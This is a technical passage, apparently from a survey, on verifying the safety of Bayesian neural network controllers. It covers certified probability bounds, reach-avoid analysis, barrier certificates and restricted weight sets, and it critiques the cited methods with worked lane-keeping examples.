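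This is the clearest evidence in the driving trials that a BNN's uncertainty can prevent a crash, though all of the benefit came from braking rather than the BNN's steering. The unprotected car crashed nearly every time, so any rule that stopped it soon enough would have produced a large gain. An ordinary network also assigns a probability to each steering class, and a threshold on that probability might have worked as well, but Michelmore and colleagues didn't test one. Like Lee and colleagues in 2018, they chose their thresholds after studying approaches to an obstacle, so a different obstacle could produce a weaker signal.

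Decision confidence is estimated from sampled weights. Reliably distinguishing a confidence of 60% from one of 70% requires an error of about 0.05, which by the same inequality takes 738 weight draws per image for 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, the car would evaluate nearly 15,000 sampled networks every second. This takes less computation than running 15,000 full networks, because only the last few layers have random weights and the rest of the network needs to run only once per image.

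### From sampling to a certified lower bound

However many draws pass a test, the next one may fail. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the individual draws with boxes of weights, an early version of the method behind the collision-avoidance certificates in the previous section. The probabilities of the verified boxes add up to a guaranteed minimum. For independent Gaussian weights with means $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$, and for $M$ boxes that don't overlap,

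$$P_{\text{safe}} \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)\right],$$

where box $i$ lets weight $j$ range from $a_{ij}$ to $b_{ij}$. Random sampling now only suggests where to place the boxes. An unlucky sample makes the bound lower than it could be, but never makes it wrong, so the result holds without any confidence level.

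The method can verify a box by passing intervals of values from layer to layer or by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions. The second approach gives tighter limits but takes about five times as long.

Wicker and colleagues tried both on a BNN that advises an aircraft to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Two of the four properties required one instruction to remain the best throughout a set of encounters, and the other two required the network never to choose a particular wrong instruction.

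| Property | Lower bound, intervals | Lower bound, linear |
|---|---|---|
| "Descend" is always the best choice | 0.9739 | 0.9798 |
| "Climb" is always the best choice | 0.9701 | 0.9867 |
| "Descend" is never the best choice | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| "Climb" is never the best choice | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

Each calculation took between 26 seconds and about 12 minutes. The bounds apply to single instructions for selected encounters, not to whole flights.

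Bounds this high require a posterior that is narrow compared with the weight changes that would alter the controller's instruction. The layer sizes imply about 7,200 weights. For one box to hold 97% of the probability, every weight must be free to move about 4.6 standard deviations either way, all at the same time, without changing the instruction. Even if 10,500 boxes, the largest number that Wicker and colleagues sampled, shared the total equally, each would need to extend more than three standard deviations either way. The draws from a BNN that is easy to certify this way therefore behave almost identically and offer little of the variety that advocates of BNNs count as redundancy.

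### Putting the distribution in the plant model

The same boxes can describe uncertainty about the plant. In their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN to predict the next state,

$$x_{k+1} = f_w\big(x_k,\pi_k(x_k)\big)+v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is Gaussian noise and the controller $\pi_k$ is deterministic. They then calculated a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps without first entering an unsafe state.

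Wicker and colleagues calculate backwards from the goal. They divide the state space into small cells and give every cell in the goal a value of 1. A cell one step from the goal receives the total probability of the weight boxes that carry every point in it into the goal. One step further back, if weight boxes with 90% of the posterior probability carry every point in a cell into cells with values of at least 0.95, that cell receives $0.9\times0.95=0.855$. Repeating this for each step gives a value for every starting cell.

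Noise lowers these values further. For each state variable, the method considers only a range that contains the noise with probability $\eta$, and treats noise outside that range as a failure. The experiments used $\eta=0.99$. With four state variables, each step multiplies the bound by $0.99^4\approx0.96$, so a cell ten steps from the goal can't have a value above 0.67, however good the controller is. Increasing $\eta$ raises this limit, but the method must check a wider range of noise.

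Wicker and colleagues also used the bound to improve the controller, training it to make the guaranteed probability as high as possible. The table compares the bounds with the success rates in 100 simulated runs that started near the goal. The puck and the hovercraft had to reach a goal in open space, and the car had to steer around a zigzag of triangular obstacles.

| Vehicle | Certified, original controller | Simulated, original controller | Certified, improved controller | Simulated, improved controller |
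|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck | 0.444 | 0.738 | 0.960 | 0.986 |
| Car | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Hovercraft | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 | 1.00 |

Only the puck clearly became safer in simulation. For the other two, the new controller was easier to certify, but the old one had already succeeded in every simulated run. The bounds can also be very conservative. In a task with an obstacle between the puck and the goal, the bound was 0 for the cells directly behind the obstacle, even though simulated runs from there reached the goal.

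The simulated runs used the BNN as the plant, so comparing the certified and simulated figures shows how tight the bound is but doesn't test whether the BNN predicts a real vehicle correctly. If the BNN is wrong about ice, both figures can be wrong even if they agree.

*Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) developed the design method further. For a point mass, the program tries 100 possible actions for each cell and time step, estimates the value of each action from 250 networks drawn from the posterior, and stores the best in a lookup table. For larger problems, it trains an ordinary neural network for each time step to steer towards cells with high values. On the hardest benchmark, the method raised the number of certifiable states more than fourfold and the average guaranteed probability more than threefold, compared with controllers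 learned from data alone. On one planar navigation task, the certified probabilities were eight to nine times higher.

The resulting controller never acts at random, so these large gains come from reasoning about uncertainty during design. However, they are gains in the guaranteed probability of safety, and a controller trained to raise that bound will tend to do well when judged by it. The computation the method requires also rises steeply with the number of state variables. With four variables, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet scale to the most advanced reinforcement-learning environments.

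#### A plant that changes at every step

The 2023 paper notes that its probabilities are based on drawing new plant weights at every time step. This is common practice and makes the backward calculation possible, because each step then depends only on the current state. But it is unrealistic for a car, whose dynamics stay much the same between steps a twentieth of a second apart.

Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the tyres are badly worn, and that worn tyres slip at every step. If a single slip causes a crash, the true probability of a safe run is 90%, because the car crashes only if the tyres are worn. A model that redraws the tyres' condition at each of 30 steps gives only $0.9^{30}\approx4\%$. If a crash takes five slips in a row, the true probability of a safe run is still 90%, since worn tyres always slip. The model that redraws the condition rarely produces five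 slips in a row, so it puts the chance of a crash at about one in 4,000 instead of the true 10%.

Assuming that the plant is redrawn at each step can make a controller look far more dangerous or far safer than it is. Overstating safety is the more worrying error. A lower bound on the probability of a safe run may be valid for the redrawn plant and still exceed the true probability for a fixed but unknown plant, because the model treats a lack of knowledge as noise.

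### One controller for most plausible plants

In *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, Leung and Paré (2025) keep the plant fixed throughout a run. A port-Hamiltonian model describes a machine by the energy it stores and loses, how its parts exchange energy, and where a motor can act. Leung and Paré assume that the designer knows everything in the model except the function that gives the stored energy in each state. They learn this function from data with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, rather than with a BNN.

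Their controller is a safety filter built on a control barrier function. This is a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge. The filter lets any ordinary controller propose an action and changes it as little as possible, subject to a limit on how fast $h$ may fall. Close to the edge, the limit approaches zero, so the state can't cross. With an uncertain plant, the condition becomes

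$$\underbrace{\nabla h\cdot\mu}_{\text{expected drift}} \;-\; \underbrace{\lambda\,\big\|\Sigma^{1/2}\nabla h\big\|}_{\text{margin for uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\nabla h\cdot G\,u}_{\text{effect of the action}} \;\ge\; -\alpha(h),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the plant's motion without control, $G$ describes the effect of the action $u$, $\lambda$ sets the size of the margin, and $\alpha$ sets the permitted rate of fall.

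Suppose $h$ is a car's distance from the lane line, the car is 10 centimetres away, and the filter permits it to approach at up to 0.1 metres per second. The car is drifting towards the line at an estimated 0.1 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A filter that used only the estimate would do nothing. One that allows for two standard deviations uses a drift of 0.2 metres per second, so it applies a steering correction of at least 0.1 metres per second away from the line.

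Uncertainty about the energy affects the safe region as well as the motion, because the safe region may depend on energy. A fast-moving arm, for example, has to stay further from a wall than a slow one. Leung and Paré therefore shrink the region to allow for errors in the learned energy. The designer chooses a risk $\eta_{\text{energy}}$ that the shrunken region is still too large and a risk $\eta_{\text{drift}}$ that the real motion lies outside the margin. Adding the two gives the guarantee:

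$$\Pr\big(\text{the plant stays safe for all time}\mid\text{data}\big)\;\ge\;1-(\eta_{\text{energy}}+\eta_{\text{drift}}).$$

With both risks at 5%, one fixed filter keeps at least 90% of the plausible plants safe forever, weighted by their posterior probability. The risk doesn't grow over time, as it does with a controller that redraws its weights, because the only random quantity is which plant the designer has.

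The guarantee holds only if the uncertainty estimates are correct over the whole operating range at once and the filter always has an acceptable action available. Leung and Paré note that any well-calibrated learning method could supply the estimates. This could include a BNN, but when Ataei and Dhiman tested dropout, they found it poorly calibrated, especially away from the training data.

In simulations of a weight on a spring, Leung and Paré learned the energy from 25 noisy observations. The filter kept the system within limits that the proposed actions would have broken. They then repeated the learning and the run many times with fresh measurement noise. Violations became more common as the chosen risks increased and less common with more training data. The observed rate agreed best with the predicted limit when the total permitted risk was high, and less well at the low risks that matter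 most for safety. Every repetition used the same spring, so the results show how often noisy data lead to an unsafe filter for one plant. That rate is related to the share of plausible plants in the guarantee but isn't the same quantity.

### Random controllers and unknown plants

A manufacturer with 10,000 cars of the same model could use either of two designs. In the first, each car draws its own controller from a posterior, and 99% of the draws are safe. In the second, every car has the same fixed controller, which is safe on 99% of the plausible plants. The expected number of unsafe cars is 100 under both designs. With the random controllers, there will almost certainly be around 100 unsafe cars. With the fixed controller, assuming that the cars behave alike, there is a 99% chance that none of the cars is unsafe and a 1% chance that all of them are.

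The manufacturer can learn a great deal about the other 9,999 cars by thoroughly testing one with the fixed controller, because they share a plant and a controller. When each car's controller is drawn at random, testing one car gives the manufacturer little information about the next car's draw. If the controllers redraw their weights at every step, even the same car may behave differently on its next run.

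More measurements of the car can reduce uncertainty about the plant, so a controller designed for that uncertainty can use smaller margins. They don't make a random controller's bad draws rarer unless someone retrains it or discards the bad weights. The manufacturer can remove the risk from random draws without more measurements, by holding the weights constant or by allowing only draws from a set that it has proved safe.

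## Proofs of safety when the weights are restricted

In 2021 Lechner and colleagues proposed that a BNN controller should use only weight vectors from a set that its designer has proved safe, and discard every other draw. Zeng and colleagues later reported larger safe sets and applied the idea to nonlinear plants. Both methods aim to prove safety for unlimited time, which no number of simulated runs can do. However, the restriction discards part of the distribution that training produced, and on some problems nearly all of it.

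### Why Gaussian weights always leave some risk

A simplified lane-keeping car shows the problem. Its offset from the lane centre, $x_t$, follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$, and its controller is $u_t=wx_t+b$. After training, $w$ and $b$ are normally distributed with means of −0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The car starts within 0.5 m of the centre, and an offset of 1 m or more is unsafe.

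With the mean weights, the offset halves at every step. But $b$ can take values above 1 or below −1, which would push a centred car out of its lane in one step. Such values lie more than ten standard deviations from the mean and have a total probability of about $1.5\times10^{-23}$. If the controller runs forever and redraws its weights at every step, the car faces at least that risk each time, so it will eventually leave the lane.

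Lechner and colleagues conclude from this reasoning that BNN controllers are usually unsafe by default. The argument shows that the probability of danger isn't zero, but not that it is large. The car in the example would wear out long before it left its lane. Lechner and colleagues still want a stricter standard, because even a 99.9% guarantee is too weak for a fleet of millions.

Physical limits on the action don't necessarily remove the risk. In one of the paper's test problems, the plant clips every action to between -1 and 1, so an extreme output does no more harm than one at the limit. But from the worst starting state, two actions at the limit in the wrong direction are enough to make the system unsafe.

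### A set of states that the car cannot leave

Lechner and colleagues restrict the weights to a box centred on their means $\mu_i$:

$$W_\epsilon=\prod_i\,[\mu_i-\epsilon,\ \mu_i+\epsilon].$$

They then look for a positive invariant, which is a set of states that the system can't leave. To prove safety, the set $I$ must contain every starting state and no unsafe state, and it must satisfy

$$f\big(x,\pi_w(x)\big)\in I\quad\text{for every } x\in I \text{ and every } w\in W_\epsilon.$$

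A car that starts in $I$ is still there after one step, therefore also after two, and so on without end.

With $\epsilon=0.2$, or two standard deviations, the invariant in the example must include more than the starting states, because a car at 0.5 m can move to $0.7\times0.5+0.2=0.55$ m. Offsets of up to 0.7 m form an invariant, because the next offset is at most $0.7\times0.7+0.2=0.69$ m. The same approach works for any $\epsilon$ below 0.25.

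The condition has to hold for every weight vector in the box at every step. The proof therefore covers a controller that keeps one draw from the box and one that redraws constantly, even if someone chose the weights to cause as much harm as possible. It also covers the mean-weight controller, which sits at the centre of the box. If the action is a single number, the proof extends to averaged actions, because the actions available from the box form an unbroken range and any average of them is the action of some weight vector in the box.

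### Finding the invariant

For a real controller, nobody can guess the invariant by hand. Lechner and colleagues search for it with a second neural network $g$, which has fixed weights and takes only the state as input. The candidate invariant is the set of states where $g(x)\ge0$. The search goes as follows:

1. Train $g$ to be positive on a sample of starting states and negative on a sample of unsafe ones.
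2. Ask a constraint solver for a counterexample. This can be a starting state outside the candidate, an unsafe state inside it, or a state from which some weights in the box carry the system out.
3. If the solver finds one, add it to the training data, retrain $g$ and ask again.
4. If the solver establishes that no counterexample exists, the proof is complete. Enlarge the box and continue from the current $g$.

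In the lane example, the first candidate might be all offsets up to 0.5 m. The solver would return the move from 0.5 m to 0.55 m, and retraining would then push the boundary outwards.

The solver has to consider all the weights in the box at once, and the products of unknown weights and unknown neuron outputs could make this difficult. Lechner and colleagues avoid these products by using ReLU neurons, whose output $z$ is never negative. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its contribution to the next neuron lies between $0.9z$ and $1.1z$, and the solver needs only these two linear limits. Negative network inputs would swap the limits, so the team splits each input into a positive and a negative part. This description is exact for the network alone, meaning that the solver finds a solution if and only if some network in the box produces a forbidden output.

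If the algorithm runs out of time, it labels the weight set unsafe, even though it has only failed to find a proof of safety. Lechner and colleagues suggest, as future work, a method for proving that a weight set is unsafe.

### Three test problems

They tested the method on three simulated plants. The first is an unstable linear system with two state variables, both of which start between −0.6 and 0.6 and must stay between −1.2 and 1.2. The second is an inverted pendulum, with a piecewise-linear approximation of its equation of motion so that a faster kind of solver can handle it. In the third, a vehicle must avoid an approaching intruder. This task has no target state to return to, so a stability proof wouldn't be suitable.

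Every controller had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. One version had random weights only from the second layer on, and the other had random weights throughout. The table gives the largest box of weights that the team could prove safe, in standard deviations ($\sigma$) either side of the mean. The number of random weights follows from the published layer sizes. In the last two columns, the search also started with a set of randomly chosen states, labelled by whether simulated runs from them ended in danger.

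| Plant | Random weights | No retraining | With retraining | Retraining and simulated labels | Time for the last search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 17 | No proof | 1.5σ | 2σ | 760 s |
| Linear system | 65 | 0.2σ | 0.5σ | 0.5σ | 96 s |
| Pendulum | 17 | No proof | 2σ | 2σ | 40 s |
| Pendulum | 65 | No proof | 0.2σ | 1.5σ | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 51 | No proof | No proof | 2σ | 154 s |
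| Collision avoidance | 115 | No proof | No proof | 1.5σ | 225 s |

The counterexamples were essential, because the first candidate worked in only one case, and only for a very small box. The simulated labels mattered most for collision avoidance, where every search without them failed. In the searches with simulated labels, making the first layer random as well reduced the verified radius on all three plants. The team tried only a few values of $\epsilon$, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

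### Learning without leaving the safe set

Lechner and colleagues also sketch how a controller could use the box to learn by trial and error. The designer proves a box safe around the current mean weights, then lets the controller drive with random weights from that box. The algorithm uses the resulting data to propose a better mean. If this mean lies outside the box, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. The designer then looks for a new safe box around the new mean.

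Random weights have a clear purpose here, as they do in Thompson sampling. The new mean is safe because it belonged to the old box, but the next box may be smaller. The team didn't test the procedure. It also needs an accurate model of the plant, and a designer who has one could let the controller explore in simulation, where crashes do no harm. The method would be more useful if the model described the car's motion well but left out something the controller had to learn on the road, such as what passengers find comfortable.

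### A band of safe actions

Zeng and colleagues treat which actions are safe and which weights produce them as separate questions. They work in continuous time. They first run the mean-weight controller in simulation and fit a simple polynomial $p(x)$ to its actions. They then look for the largest $\gamma$ for which any controller whose action stays between $p(x)-\gamma$ and $p(x)+\gamma$ is safe.

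A barrier certificate proves that the band is safe. Like the control barrier function in Leung and Paré's safety filter, it is a function $B(x)$ whose zero level marks a boundary that the system can't cross. It must be at least zero at every starting state and below zero at every unsafe state. Wherever $B(x)=0$, $B(x)$ must increase as the system moves, whichever action in the band the controller takes.

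For the lane example, let $u$ now be the car's sideways speed, let $p(x)=-0.5x$, and let $B(x)=0.81-x^2$, which puts the boundary at 0.9 m. If the action differs from $p(x)$ by $e$, then at $x=0.9$

$$\dot B=-2x(-0.5x+e)=0.81-1.8e.$$

This is positive as long as $e$ is below 0.45. Any controller is therefore safe if its speed always differs from $-0.5x$ by less than 0.45 metres per second, however it computes that speed.

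Finding the certificate and the widest band together is a hard optimisation problem. Zeng and colleagues require certain combinations of $B$ and the plant's equations to be sums of squared polynomials, which can never be negative. A numerical solver can check this requirement, but it is stricter than necessary, so the resulting band may be narrower than the widest safe one.

The remaining task is to find weights that keep the network's actions in the band. The algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior, builds a small box around it and divides the state space into cells. At the centre of each cell, it bounds the largest difference between the network's action and $p(x)$, then adds the most this difference could grow between the centre and a corner. If the total exceeds $\gamma$ in any cell, the algorithm discards the box. Otherwise it adds the box to the safe weight set. After up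 to 5,000 draws, the safe weight set is a union of boxes, which can follow the shape of the safe region better than one box around the mean.

The test is stricter than necessary. It requires the actions to stay in the band throughout the state space, but the certificate depends on them only at the boundary. In the lane example, this reduces the permitted box around the mean from 2.37 to 2.25 standard deviations. The algorithm also checks more cells as the number of state variables grows, and Zeng and colleagues list the time this takes as a problem for future work.

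Their theorem assumes that the weights change continuously over time. Redrawing them makes the action jump, which the theorem doesn't formally cover, though the argument should still hold because the car's position can't jump. A digital controller that holds each action until its next update is a more serious exception. With $u=-50x$, a continuously updated controller returns the car smoothly to the centre, but one that updates 20 times a second moves the car from $x$ to $x-50x/20=-1.5x$ between updates, so it swings from side to side by a growing amount. The discrete-time proofs of Lechner and colleagues account for the delay between updates but not for the system's motion during that delay.

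### How the results compare

Zeng and colleagues ran their method on the published controllers from the three earlier test problems. The table compares Lechner and colleagues' single box with Zeng and colleagues' box around the mean, and gives the reported share of the posterior for each set. The last column is for the union of all boxes.

| Plant and random layers | Radius, Lechner | Radius, Zeng | Share, Lechner's box | Share, Zeng's central box | Share, Zeng's union |
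|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, later layers | 2σ | 2.0σ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| Linear, all layers | 0.5σ | 2.3σ | $3.6\times10^{-41}$ | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Pendulum, later layers | 2σ | 2.4σ | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Pendulum, all layers | 1.5σ | 2.4σ | $9.0\times10^{-7}$ | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Collision avoidance, later layers | 2σ | 3.4σ | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | 1.5σ | 3.0σ | $7.0\times10^{-11}$ | 0.71 | 0.95 |

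Zeng and colleagues also tested six nonlinear plants with two to seven state variables, including a simple car, a bicycle and a model of chemical oscillations in slime mould cells. They trained the controllers, again with 16 hidden neurons, to imitate a model predictive controller. The central boxes held 54% to 84% of the posterior, and the reported figures for the unions were 95% to 98%.

The two teams may not have proved the same statement, which makes the apparently enormous improvement over the earlier method hard to interpret. One team models the plant in discrete steps and the other in continuous motion, so their versions of it can differ. The shares also depend heavily on the number of weights and on how the boxes are added up.

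### Why small boxes hold so little of the posterior

If a box extends $k$ standard deviations either side of each mean and the $n$ weights are independent and normally distributed, its share of the posterior is

$$\big(2\Phi(k)-1\big)^n.$$

If a box spans ±2σ for each weight, each weight has a 95.45% chance of falling within its range. The chance that all of them do is $0.9545^{17}\approx45\%$ for 17 weights, as in the table, and about 1% for 100 weights. A typical draw of 100 weights has four or five outside their ranges, and one is enough to put the whole draw outside the box.

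An interval of ±0.5σ contains only 38% of each weight's probability, which explains the tiny figure for the linear system. That figure, $3.6\times10^{-41}$, corresponds to 97 weights, but the published layer sizes imply 65, which would give about $8\times10^{-28}$. The published controllers may receive the positive and negative parts of each input separately, which would bring the count to 97. With either count, a controller that drew weights from the posterior and discarded unsafe draws would almost never find a usable one.

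A somewhat wider box would hold far more of the posterior. For 90% of it, ±3.3σ is enough with 100 weights, and ±5.9σ is enough even with 30 million, as in the model car's camera networks. But the proof has to cover the case where all the weights reach the ends of their ranges together, in the most harmful combination. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs. If every weight shifts by one standard deviation in the harmful direction, the total effect is 1,000 times that of a single shift. Independent random shifts of the same size would typically add up to only about 32 times, because most of them cancel. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from combinations that random draws would hardly ever produce.

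#### Adding up overlapping boxes

The share of a union of boxes is harder to calculate than the share of one box, because adding up the boxes' shares is correct only if they don't overlap. Zeng and colleagues say their algorithm removes duplicates with a method from Wicker and colleagues (2020) and then calculates the probability with the error function.

The boxes must have overlapped heavily at first. For 5,000 boxes to cover 0.90 of the posterior, each must hold at least 0.018% of it on average. Boxes centred on random draws of 97 weights need a half-width of about 2.4σ to hold that much, at which about 19 in 20 pairs overlap.

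Wicker and colleagues describe merging overlapping boxes one dimension at a time. If this means replacing two boxes with the smallest box that encloses both, the result includes weights that nobody has checked. Two squares with sides of 2, offset by 1 in both directions, cover an area of 7, but the enclosing square has an area of 9. In 97 dimensions, the enclosing box would have more than $10^{16}$ times the volume of the original pair. Cutting out the overlaps exactly would avoid this error, but removing one box from another can leave up to 194 pieces, and this would have to be repeated for thousands of boxes.

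It is unclear from either description which of these the code does, so the reported shares for the unions, including the 0.90, need confirmation. An easy, direct check would be to draw 10,000 weight vectors from the posterior and count how many lie in at least one of the original verified boxes. This would give the true share to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. An error in the share wouldn't invalidate the safety proof, as long as the controller uses only the original boxes and not the merged ones.

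#### Drawing from what is left

The controller can still draw safe weights when only a small share of draws would be safe. If the weights are independent, it can draw each one directly from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the box of safe weights. This gives exactly the same distribution as discarding unsafe draws, without the wait for a safe one.

Wicker and colleagues noted in 2023 that the method of Lechner and colleagues changes the posterior that training produced, so that only safe weights keep any probability. Cutting off a normal distribution at ±2σ reduces its standard deviation by 12%, and cutting it off at ±0.5σ reduces it by 72%. A monitor that measured disagreement between draws from the restricted posterior would therefore underestimate the uncertainty. The controller could measure its uncertainty with unrestricted draws and steer with only the safe ones, but the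 proof would then cover the steering and not how well the monitor works.

### What the proofs cover

All these proofs assume that the designer knows the plant exactly, that the controller measures the state without error and that nothing disturbs the system. Restricting the weights therefore doesn't guarantee safety when the real plant differs from the one in the proof, as when a car's tyres are worn. The pendulum proof of Lechner and colleagues applies to the version with straight-line segments. Both methods also rely on numerical solvers, which accept constraints that hold to within a small tolerance. A fully rigorous proof would have to account for rounding errors, as Cyranka and colleagues did in their proofs about bad runs.

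The proofs do show that the controller tolerates any error that keeps its weights inside the box, whatever the cause. For example, storing weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers to save memory changes each weight by at most 0.004, a small fraction of the 0.2 that the lane example allows. The proof would not cover a memory fault that turned a weight of 0.5 into 50. An ordinary network can have the same guarantee, because a designer can draw a box around its fixed weights and verify it in the same way. The designer could then base the box's width on the hardware's actual errors instead of a posterior.

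The mean-weight controller inherits the whole guarantee without any randomness. It is also better protected against disturbances that the proof leaves out. Suppose that a crosswind in the lane example can push the car by up to $d$ metres at every step. With random weights from the ±2σ box, the car stays within an offset of $r$ if

$$0.7r+0.2+d\le r.$$

Since $r$ must be below 1 m, the controller can withstand a wind push of just under 10 cm per step. With the mean weights, the condition is $0.5r+d\le r$ and the limit is just under 50 cm. The random weights therefore reduce the push the controller can withstand by four-fifths. In this example, a wider safe weight set shows that the controller tolerates more randomness, but not that the randomness makes it more robust.

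### Later work on BNN safety

In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio find larger safe weight sets for single predictions. Their algorithm enlarges each box of weights until the safety check fails, instead of testing boxes of a fixed size. A second version uses gradients to extend a box further in the directions that harm safety least. On image classifiers, the guaranteed probabilities were up to 40% tighter than those from the earlier method.

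One of their examples shows how poorly a single centred box can fit the set of safe weights. A tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, each with a standard normal distribution, and sets negative results to zero after each multiplication. For an input of 1, the output is safe if it is at most 1. A square box around the mean can extend only to ±1σ before it includes unsafe weights, so it holds 47% of the posterior, although about 95% of draws are safe. A negative first weight always gives an output of zero, but a centred box can't extend further in the negative direction without also extending further in the positive one.

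Batten and colleagues say the approach of Lechner and colleagues can be used only for small networks. But Batten and colleagues don't deal with closed loops, where the checker also has to find an invariant or a barrier.

The safety proofs also do not cover random disturbances. In the slides for *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner lists a random controller combined with a random plant as future work. He already had a method for an ordinary controller on a random plant. It trains a network $V$ that is never negative and whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its target region. If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability one, and $V$ bounds the average time this takes. He tested the method on a two-dimensional system and a pendulum, using controllers with two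 hidden layers of 128 neurons each. These controllers were much larger than the BNNs in the safety proofs, but he proved stability rather than safety.

### Certified controllers with fixed weights

Several other methods guarantee the safety of ordinary neural controllers. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and others train the controller and a neural barrier certificate at the same time, so the controller can adapt to make the proof easier. The BNN methods instead take a trained posterior and look for safe parts of it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer reuse safety results from control theory to verify neural controllers over unlimited time.

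*Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) comes closest to finding a set of safe weights for an ordinary network. A ReLU network's output is linear within each of many regions of the state space, and the hidden layers alone determine where those regions lie. The training method can therefore adjust the output layer until the linear rule in every relevant region is safe, without moving the regions. It produces a single network whose weights satisfy the safety conditions.

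Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, use a band of actions much like that of Zeng and colleagues. They train an ordinary network to imitate a model predictive controller with less computation. They design the controller to remain safe and stable even if every action is wrong by up to $\epsilon$, so both guarantees also hold for the network if its error never exceeds $\epsilon$.

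Small action errors can add up over the planning horizon, so the original controller has to keep extra distance from every limit. If an error of $\epsilon$ can move the state by at most $L_u\epsilon$, and the plant can multiply an existing deviation by at most $L_x$ per step, the margin after $n$ steps is

$$\frac{L_x^n-1}{L_x-1}\,L_u\epsilon.$$

If the error moves a car by 1 mm at each step, the margin after 20 steps is 5.7 cm with $L_x=1.1$ and 6.6 m with $L_x=1.5$. The second margin is wider than a traffic lane, so the method suits plants in which deviations grow slowly.

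To bound the network's error, the team limits how quickly both controllers' actions can change with the state and trains on states that are close together. Suppose every state is within 1 cm of a training example, the error at the examples is at most 0.1 degrees, and the difference between the two controllers can change by at most 20 degrees per metre. The error is then at most 0.3 degrees everywhere. As with a grid of cells, the number of examples needed grows steeply with the number of state variables.

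Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables. They assume a known plant, as do the proofs for BNNs. But only their network's imitation error has to fit within the band of permitted actions, whereas a BNN controller must also fit the variation between its weight draws within that band.
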